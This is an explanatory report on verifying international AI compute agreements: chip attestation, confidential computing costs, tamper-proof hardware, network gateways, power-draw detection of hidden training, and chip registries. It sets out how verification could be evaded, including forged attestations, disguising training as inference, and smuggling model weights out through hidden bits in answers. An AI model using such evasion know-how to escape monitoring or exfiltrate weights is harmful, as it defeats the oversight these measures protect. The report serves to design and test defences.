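The AI chip's report covers the chip but not the program that sends it work. That program runs on the server's main processor, inside a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-defined computer that the processor encrypts and isolates from the server's owner. Some Intel and AMD processors can do this, and they sign their own reports, which include a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. A verifier therefore needs both reports. Neither covers weights or training data that the program loads later, unless the program also hashes those and adds the hashes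 to the signed evidence.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid pair of reports is good evidence that particular software started on a particular chip and processor, but it doesn't show that the software does what the developer claims. To check a claim that a program logs every training batch, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash. One undisclosed compiler setting can prevent a match, as it did with the quantized models. And because the measurements are taken at launch, they may not change if an attacker takes over the program while it is running.

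The reports also contain nothing about other machines. To rule out an undeclared run elsewhere, the verifier would need a complete list of chips and a report from each one.

Even confirming which machine is at the other end of a connection is difficult. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to the connection that carries it. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server's report and diverting the client's data to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A prover who owns both machines would be well placed to try a similar attack, presenting a compliant server's report as if it came from a noncompliant one.

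### What confidential computing costs

Attestation is one part of *confidential computing*, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. Confidential computing encrypts data on the way between the main processor and the AI chip and, on newer machines, between AI chips. Encryption takes time, and few developers would accept a large slowdown to help a verifier.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured how much confidential computing slows a language model on the H100. The model produced text at a rate 4 to 8% lower, and the loss was smaller with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a newer chip, the B200, by running each workload on the same server with confidential computing on and then off.

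| Work on B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One chip answering prompts, standard software | 34–39% |
| One chip answering prompts, adapted software | About 1% |
| Four chips serving a model with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Eight chips serving the same model | About 3% |
| Eight chips serving the same model, very short answers | About 14% |
| Eight chips training a model | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from commands rather than bulk data. Each command from the main processor to the AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer under encryption. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step, and each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Bundling the commands in advance removes most of this delay, but it can't remove the delay from encrypting traffic between chips, which explains the higher figure for training. At a 10% slowdown, training Llama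 3.1 405B would have taken at least 3 million more chip-hours.

In an April 2026 review of hardware mechanisms, Ansari still described the lack of support for several chips at once as the main limitation of confidential computing for AI. The B200 results show that this no longer holds within a single server. But Meta trained Llama on the equivalent of up to about 2,000 such servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect with low overhead. They also assumed the system was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes. Both list Confidential.ai as their affiliation, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead.

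### Which services let customers check

Anyone can rent an attested AI chip. Google Cloud offers H100 machines with Intel's protection, as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes. It is a different matter for people who use a company's model through its online service. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a September sequel to the hardware review, looked at what four providers documented in May:

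| Provider | Protected hardware for rent | Attestation in its AI model service |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Confidential virtual machines and an attestation service | Not for Gemini or partner models on Vertex AI |
| Amazon | Nitro Enclaves, which protect work on the main processor | Not on Bedrock |
| Anthropic | Not applicable | None documented |
| OpenAI | Not applicable | None documented |

Ansari calls this partial support from one vendor. The September paper still rates attested inference "near-term", or two to three years away, because the hardware is on sale and providers only have to build it into their products. A signed certificate for every answer, linking it to the prompt, the weights and the protected machine, would take more research. Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning text so they can recognise it when a customer sends it back, but an outsider can't tell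 from the signature which weights produced the answer.

The same paper considers twelve combinations of attacker role and skill. It finds attested inference adequate against two, partly adequate against six, inadequate against one and not applicable to the other three. None of the twenty mechanisms it assesses is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### When the prover owns the server

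Chipmakers designed confidential computing for customers who rent someone else's machine. A verifier often distrusts the owner of the machine, who can open it.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a physical attack called TEE.fail. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as cheap and simple. The attacker needs a small piece of hardware, control of the operating system and about three minutes at the server. The attack defeats the newest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. SecurityWeek reported that NVIDIA's attestation also fails, because it relies on the virtual machine on the main processor.

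Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google followed in 2026 with DDRop, an attack that also needs brief physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the equipment costs under $200. On Intel's system, the researchers could take over protected virtual machines and forge attestations, but the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's. A simple software patch can't fix the weakness.

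The vendors don't dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its products, and Intel and AMD both gave the same answer to DDRop. That position is reasonable for cloud customers, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose a great deal if it attacked its own clients. But it leaves out the most likely case for a verifier, in which the prover attacks a server in its own building. If the prover is willing to cheat, an attestation from such a server is weak evidence unless someone else controls access to the room. The evidence is stronger when the developer rents its chips, because it would then need an accomplice at the cloud company.

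### Counting operations on the chip

Several proposals involve building hardware specifically for verification. The simplest hardware would count operations, so training compute could be measured instead of estimated.

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and data traffic. They were added for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari considers them suitable for a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but the weakest option against an adversary. They may also be difficult to combine with attestation. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tools deliberately stop tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. A trustworthy counter would need its own protected channel for sending data off the chip.

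James Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, although each one is exposed on the chip. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for the defences used in smartcards and payment terminals.

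Even a tamper-proof counter would not be enough by itself to identify a training run. When a run on 16,384 chips reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, each chip has done about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Any H100 working at 40% utilisation does that many in 18 days, whatever it is working on. The verifier also has to know which chips worked together, and on what.

### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design called FlexHEG that could record how an AI chip is used. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and an extra chip called the *guarantee processor*. Instructions and data going into or out of the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, hash the training data and check whether the work follows agreed rules. It then signs the result. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism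 that wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. The AI chip might still compute after that, but it could no longer produce a valid record. Optionally, the mechanism can also blow fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently.

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a safety test. The guarantee processors in a cluster would sign records of the work they monitored, and the verifier would add these up, counting each operation only once. If the records accounted for everything a chip could have done in a given month, they would also be evidence of what it did not do, such as take part in another training run.

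*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for a guarantee processor that is fast enough to carry out the checks and has a reliable clock for rules that depend on time. Certification could follow FIPS 140-3, an existing standard for hardware security modules. In the mildest version, the processor only issues a signed certificate, which the owner may show to others or keep private.

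The design puts its defences in one place, so they are easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole scheme. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor.

### How long new hardware would take

Ansari's two papers rate the main mechanisms as follows:

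| Mechanism | Readiness | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that builds on today's commercial chips | Near-term | April 2026 |
| Attested inference | Near-term | September 2026 |
| Signed certificate for every answer | Requires R&D | September 2026 |
| Attestation of AI work that can withstand a hostile owner | Requires R&D | April 2026 |
| Operation counters on the chip | Requires R&D | April 2026 |
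| Verifiable claims through FlexHEG | Requires R&D | April 2026 |
| Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D | April 2026 |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D; politically speculative | April 2026 |

In the April paper, "requires R&D" means that an idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The September paper adds a rough duration of five to ten years.

Aarne and colleagues estimated more specifically in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. Ansari adopts this estimate. If a company started at the end of 2026, the hardware would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Work on the components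 continues, including a 2026 proposal by Happel, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, for tamper-proof enclosures around AI chips.

The four years for adoption matter because a rule-breaker can keep using older chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists large stockpiles of chips that lack the mechanism as one way around it. Baker and colleagues note that on-chip verification may require owners to replace insecure chips, which would be expensive for anyone who has recently equipped a data centre with them.

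### Trusting the manufacturer

NVIDIA supplies the fused key, the certificates, the list of withdrawn certificates and the expected measurements used in the H100's attestation. A dishonest manufacturer could sign altered firmware and add its hash to the expected measurements, and the verifier's comparison would still succeed.

Outsiders have few ways to find out because much of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers that an H100 exposes to the rest of the server. In confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million fields still returned values, and public documentation doesn't explain what all of them do. They also found that details of some messages between the main processor and the AI chip travel unencrypted, and that an attacker might reorder or repeat the commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

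A regulator checking a company in its own country may decide to trust the manufacturer even though the manufacturer sells to the developer. A rival government probably would not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel are only some of the companies that could put a weakness into a chip or server. Open-source processors are a precedent for designs that everyone can inspect, but they are far slower than AI chips. The paper suggests that mutual confidence might take years of collaboration.

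Inspecting a chip's design is not enough, because the factory might produce something else. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues reviewed ways to check chips during design and manufacture and concluded that no single technique is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a flaw in a design component from another company, in the silicon or in the packaging, and nobody could patch it after delivery.

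### Switching chips off from a distance

Some of the same proposals would let a regulator stop a chip as well as check it. The chip would need a signed licence that someone has to renew periodically. In a scheme Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks functions of a processor.

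Whoever issues the licences could also use them for blackmail. Today that power would mostly fall to the United States, and a country whose hospitals and banks depended on imported chips would have good reason to fear it. Anyone who stole the licensing key might be able to extort everyone at once. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off a member's reactors.

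Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. FlexHEG's designers similarly propose that a licence could require the consent of all or most of a group of governments. It is then hard to decide what the chips should do when a government doesn't answer. If they stop, a government can veto a licence by staying silent, and if they keep running, it can protect a violator the same way.

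Verification does not need an off-switch, because a chip can sign records without being able to shut anything down. Those records could still embarrass the chip's owner. FlexHEG separates the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. Buyers would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not added a hidden switch.

### Is evidence of tampering enough?

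No known enclosure will keep out a government with a well-equipped laboratory forever. Ansari argues that none has to, because the right standard depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid reporting rules will mostly attack software, and signed firmware can stop much of that. Well-funded criminals can also attack the hardware, so the aim is to make this cost more than following the rules. A state can edit individual chips under a microscope, but doing so to thousands would be impractical. It would therefore be enough for a state's tampering to leave traces that an inspector could find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on evidence rather than unbreakable locks.

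The numbers partly support this. Finishing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the owner has 100,000 chips and every chip must attest regularly, the owner has to tamper with about 3% of them to hide the run. An inspector who examines 91 chips at random then has a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the inspector recognises only one altered chip in ten, a 95% chance of detection requires examining about 920 chips, which is still less than 1% of the total. The calculation no longer holds if the verifier requires reports from only some chips, because the owner can then leave the others out.

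It also assumes that tampering leaves a trace. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 used a removable device outside the processor, so a seal on the AI chip alone would not reveal them. The seal would have to cover every component the attestation depends on, or a camera would have to watch the server. FlexHEG moves in this direction by putting the AI chip's memory inside the enclosure and signing records there. However, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that existing tamper-evident and tamper-proof designs may be insufficient for high-stakes international use. Physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or a chip's logical design, so the paper recommends that the parties develop new defences together.

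Inspections may also come too late. An inspector who finds a broken seal six months after a 90-day training run can prove a violation, but the developer may already have copied the model elsewhere. Late detection then helps only if the prospect of punishment deters developers beforehand. Seals can also break by accident. If one chip enclosure in a thousand failed this way each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would have 100 accidental breaks to explain, and inspectors could mistake deliberate tampering for another accident.

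The argument is therefore strongest for a national regulator, who can visit often, demand explanations and impose fines. It is weakest against a state that controls part of the supply chain, a threat Ansari considers more serious than attacks on individual chips. If someone alters a batch of chips before it leaves the factory, the seals are intact and every chip looks the same. The inspector would have to compare the silicon with a trusted design, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design files as an open research problem. A verifier that can't make this comparison may prefer to use its own measuring devices outside the chip.

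## Measuring a data centre from outside its chips

A data centre's operator controls the software on its chips, including the software that reads their built-in sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator could invent sensor readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while running something else. A verifier that clamps its own meter around a power cable, or puts its own device on a network cable, doesn't have to trust that software or the chips' manufacturer. But the verifier needs access to the building, and probably has to keep watch there so that nobody tampers with the instrument or runs another cable that bypasses it.

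Computation uses power even when its results never leave the building, so measuring the power a data centre draws can provide evidence of work that its network traffic may not reveal.

### A gateway on the network cables

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for the links between a data centre and the outside world. Traffic on these links travels in small units called packets. Each packet has contents and a header, which works like an address label. A packet with part of a model's answer to a customer would pass through the gateway like this:

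1. The server that ran the model sends the packet across the building's internal network. It normally reaches the gateway unencrypted, because encryption for the outside world happens later. If the internal links are encrypted too, the prover has to keep the keys.
2. A component called an *active warden* cleans the header. A sender can fill some header fields freely, for instance by choosing one port number over another, and could use them to hide messages. The warden overwrites these fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still arrive.
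3. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. A processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
5. The hash travels to the verifier on a separate optical fibre. A *passive splitter*, which divides the light in two without any electronics, gives the prover a copy. The prover can check that the hash is correct and that nothing else went to the verifier.
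6. The cleaned packet continues to the customer.

The random numbers in step 2 must not come from one side alone, since that side could hide a message in them. The prover and the verifier therefore each commit to a number, then they reveal and combine the numbers. They do this in bulk beforehand so that packets don't have to wait. Splitters inside the gateway let both sides check that the warden used the agreed numbers. As a result, the two rivals don't have to find a processor for the gateway that they both trust.

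When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover has to find the work that produced it. For example, if each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover sends both prompts and both answers to a separate facility, which re-runs the work and recreates the stream of packets. Covering more packets with each hash reduces the number of hashes but increases the re-running needed for each challenge.

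The verifier could guess the contents of a very small group, because one token in a standard wrapper leaves only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

### What the gateway would cost

Cankaya and colleagues deliberately assume the most wasteful arrangement, with one token and one hash per packet. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs used only to answer customers, they estimate a year's storage as follows.

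| Quantity | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 100,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hashes, which the verifier stores | 32 bytes per packet | 200 petabytes |
| Plaintext, which the prover stores | 200 bytes per packet | 1,260 petabytes |
| Disks for the plaintext | 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes at €500 | €22.5 million |

The disks would cost less than 1% as much as such a data centre. That estimate covers a single copy of the data and excludes the servers needed to run the disks, but compression and better packing could shrink the data by several orders of magnitude. Hashing 100 packets together would alone cut the verifier's share to 2 petabytes.

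Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Most of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar network taps to timestamp trades. But nobody has built and tested the complete gateway. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much.

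### What the gateway would miss

The gateway is meant to make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it does not stop a developer from training an undeclared model inside. It works only if every route out passes through it, so someone also has to watch for radio transmitters, signals on the power lines and people carrying disks.

The largest remaining leak is information hidden in the model's answers, within the small differences that replay has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs ran at full capacity and the prover controlled every answer, it could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results on every run would prevent most of this leakage. It would still be very hard to stop the prover from leaking a short secret, such as the answer to one important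 question.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough challenged hashes check out, the prover would not have had spare capacity for hidden work. This argument holds only for chips that the declared work keeps busy. If customer traffic uses 60% of the data centre's capacity, the hashes provide no evidence about the other 40%. Taps on the internal cables between chips might provide that evidence, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe them separately. The other option is to measure the data centre's electricity use.

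### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every operation on a chip uses energy, but a meter can't show exactly how many operations took place because the energy per operation varies. Multiplying by zero flips fewer transistors than multiplying two long numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less energy than 16-bit. An operator can run the declared work in a low-energy way and put the energy saved towards hidden work, while keeping the total within what the declared work alone could have used.

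Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work could hide this way:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

"Overhead" is what the chip uses apart from the arithmetic. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

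They measured these quantities on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip. Declared 16-bit work took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and hidden 8-bit work took as little as 0.51. The worst case for the verifier is when declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The 1.09-picojoule range for declared work can then hide 8-bit work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 90% of that capacity. An uncertainty of 41 watts in the overhead adds another 26%, so the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

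This is an upper limit, since it assumes the operator achieves the best value of every quantity at once. In a real test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the permitted energy.

Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own chips shows how much energy it should have taken. This lowers the limit on hidden work to 34%, but only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the prover's chips, and no method for measuring that is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%. Adding assumptions about the type of hidden work and the state of the chip lowers the limit to 5.9%. If that share applied to a data centre with 100,000 chips, which the paper did not test, it would equal the full capacity of 5,900 chips. The 90-day run at the EU's threshold needed only about 3,250 H100s.

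### The rhythm of training

The pattern of power use over time reveals more than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, in a cycle that takes about a second. The power use of the whole building rises and falls with this cycle, whereas chips handling customers' requests have no common rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, test a detector that uses a method from sonar to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The detector needs only two power readings a second, which a meter can take where power enters the building. In five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without one. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 59% when it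 drifted slightly.

Extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was the only one of eight ways to hide training that defeated the detector. The strongest version went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but in small experiments it required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same training result.

All of the power data came from a simulation, and in the basic test the training run accounted for 90% of the AI load. Other machinery with a cycle of about a second could set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues also did not model a battery large enough to remove the signal by smoothing out the building's power use completely. A verifier can't treat every such battery as suspicious, because operators may smooth their demand simply to protect the electricity grid.

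### Recognising training on a single chip

Measurements close to the chip contain more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been fitted on. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, when the current drops because the chip is mostly moving data through memory.

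Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. To test the classifier against unfamiliar disguises, they held out each disguise in turn and fitted the classifier to the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth, "diluted LoRA". LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and this disguise scatters a few LoRA updates among a lot of ordinary inference. An extra rule that looks for the brief drop in current raised detection to at least 98%. They wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, however, so the improvement doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. For the four models with published timings, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

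In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip, using the chips' own sensors, read once a second. Their classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the non-training samples as training. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and refitted the classifier. It detected every disguise it had been fitted to. In the last round, they designed disguises around the previous classifier's weaknesses, and the new classifier detected 43 to 87% of those it had not been fitted to. These results apply only if the operator can't falsify the sensor readings, and preventing that would require new protection on the chip.

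### Learning only the permitted work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may fail when an operator disguises training in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the operator declare what the chip will do. The verifier records the current during that work, and a detector later flags anything that differs from that recording.

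Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson trained the detector, an *isolation forest*, only on recordings of this work. It measures how many random splits of the data it takes to separate a new five-second recording from the training recordings. Unusual recordings take fewer splits. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work.

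The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. These windows included training disguised in five ways, such as by running it alongside inference or making its timing irregular.

Kimpson also tested the detector as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. On the test day, 188 episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

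| Study | Sensor | Detector learned from | Main result | Hardest disguise not used in fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors on nine types of chip | Training, other work and disguises | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | Training, other work and disguises | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200 | Declared work only | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9% flagged, but no test of diluted LoRA |

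The last column makes Kimpson's method look better than the evidence allows, because his recordings did not include diluted LoRA, the type of disguise that had caused the most trouble for the other two methods. When he fitted a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's to recordings from his own chip, it also caught all 188 episodes. Classifiers fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's data did worse on his chip. One flagged all the declared prompt-reading as training, and another missed all of one side-by-side run. The two set-ups sampled and filtered the current differently, which may partly explain the worse results.

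An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm almost all the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. The verifier therefore needs a recording of every kind of work the operator declares. If one is missing, the detector raises alarms whenever the chip does that work, so the mistake is easy to notice. A dishonest recording is more dangerous because it can cause the detector to miss hidden training without warning. The verifier has to supervise the recording and later run its own training to test the detector.

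The experiment also used a small model, with 168 million parameters (about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B), running on a single chip. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work. Unlike Rahman and Tajdari, Kimpson did not test an opponent who studies the detector and adapts to it. His results show that the approach can work on a known chip with a short list of permitted tasks, but not what share of hidden training it would catch in a commercial data centre.

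### 11,000 false alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip. If each of 100,000 GPUs raised false alarms independently at the same rate, the verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour, or three every second. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, the verifier would need about 1,900 inspectors working at all times.

The true number could be much higher or lower, since the estimate depends on a single alarm, raised during 8.35 hours in which the chip was idle. The monitor raised none while the chip generated answers, but that part of the test lasted only 28 minutes. That result is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. To show with 95% confidence that those 100,000 chips would produce no more than one false alarm an hour in total, a verifier would need about 300,000 GPU-hours of declared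 work without a false alarm. A thousand chips could supply that in 12 or 13 days.

**Pooling across chips.** A large training run uses many chips at once, so the verifier can ignore isolated alarms. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds and there are 11,000 an hour, about 32 of the 100,000 chips will be in false alarm at any moment. If inspectors respond only when 100 chips are in alarm together, independent false alarms will almost never trigger an inspection. A hidden run on 3,250 chips would reach that threshold within seconds, provided the detector works as well on a large cluster as on one chip. A run on 50 chips would usually go unnoticed, but 50 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 16 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

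Pooling fails when false alarms have a common cause. A software update could change the current on every chip in the building and set off thousands of alarms at once, as a large hidden run would. This worry seems realistic, because a simpler detector that Kimpson fitted to a few minutes of answer generation from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Recording the declared work over several days should help, and the operator could be required to announce updates so that the verifier can make new recordings.

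**Pooling over time.** A verifier can also combine many measurements before deciding. In the simulated data centre, most five-minute tests missed the strongest disguise, but combining a day's measurements caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. The false-alarm rate was 0.1% per day-long observation, or about one false alarm in 1,000 days for a building with one meter. Pooling delays the verifier's response, and a whole-building meter can't show which chips to inspect.

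**Follow-up checks.** Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation. A program could do the first check automatically by requesting the records of what the chip was doing at that moment, comparing them with the hashes from the gateway and re-running a short piece of the work. If this resolved 99.9% of the alarms, people would have to look at about 11 an hour.

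The verifier could also investigate a random sample of the alarms. Suppose that a hidden run sets off one alarm on each of its 3,250 chips, in an hour that also has 11,000 false alarms. More than a fifth of all alarms would then be real, and a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. The verifier would still have to tell the real alarms from the false ones. Re-running the work would not have resolved the one false alarm in Kimpson's test, because the chip was idle and there was no work to re-run. In such a case the verifier would need other evidence that the chip was idle, such as data from a tap on its internal network cable.

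## Finding chips and data centres nobody declared

Power meters, network taps and re-run samples only work on chips the verifier knows about. Suppose a company owns 13,250 H100s, declares 10,000 honestly and keeps the other 3,250 in a warehouse abroad. It would pass every check on the declared chips, yet those 3,250 could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If those checks caught 99% of violations and the search for hidden sites caught 30%, anyone who wanted to cheat would use a hidden site and go undetected 70% of the time.

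*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. The proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips would reduce the need to search for hidden ones, because if every new chip went straight into a monitored building, the verifier would only have to search for old chips once, when the agreement began.

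### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry would give each AI chip an identity number at the factory and record every later owner and location. Very few companies can make these chips, which makes a registry more practical. TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three companies make the memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Ansari rates registries as near-term.

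Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. As with false records, 299 random checks would very probably reveal a loss of 1% of registered chips. Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to deal with, though the verifier might be able to trace many of them.

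Resale and disposal are weak points. Both the seller and the buyer should report a sale, so the verifier can compare their reports. Someone also has to witness the destruction of old chips, because an owner could otherwise list working chips as scrap. Physical counts can go wrong too. In a US smuggling case, people linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the stickers off genuine servers, then stuck them on dummies to fool compliance officers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. An inspector would do better to have each chip sign a message with its built-in key (attestation).

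Customs records already allow a rougher check. Ansari cites research that used them to identify countries that restricted chips probably pass through on their way elsewhere.

### Identifying cloud customers

A developer can also train an undeclared model on rented chips. *Know-your-customer* rules, which come from banking, require a cloud provider to establish who controls an account, including the ultimate owners, and what they want the chips for.

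A customer can get around this by splitting the work. Ansari mentions a RAND calculation for BLOOM, an open language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. One proposal is for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. This would expose a customer who splits a run into many jobs at one provider. Providers would have to share information to catch someone who uses several providers or names.

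A US rule announced on 16 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Nvidia has since asked cloud companies to guarantee that restricted firms will not use their chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, but somebody still has to check those guarantees.

### Looking for buildings and power lines

A data centre can be identified from above by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Infrared images can also help, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature day and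 night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

Large sites also need heavy power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power. It suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has been turned into a data centre. Utility records can narrow the search, since data centres draw steady power around the clock and offices don't. But chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Unlike satellite images, utility records are also available to a verifier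 only if the utility cooperates.

A seller can use power contracts to check a buyer. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for use in Thailand. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space needed to house them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plans are not a warning sign, and that start-ups can use servers to raise money for data centre space.

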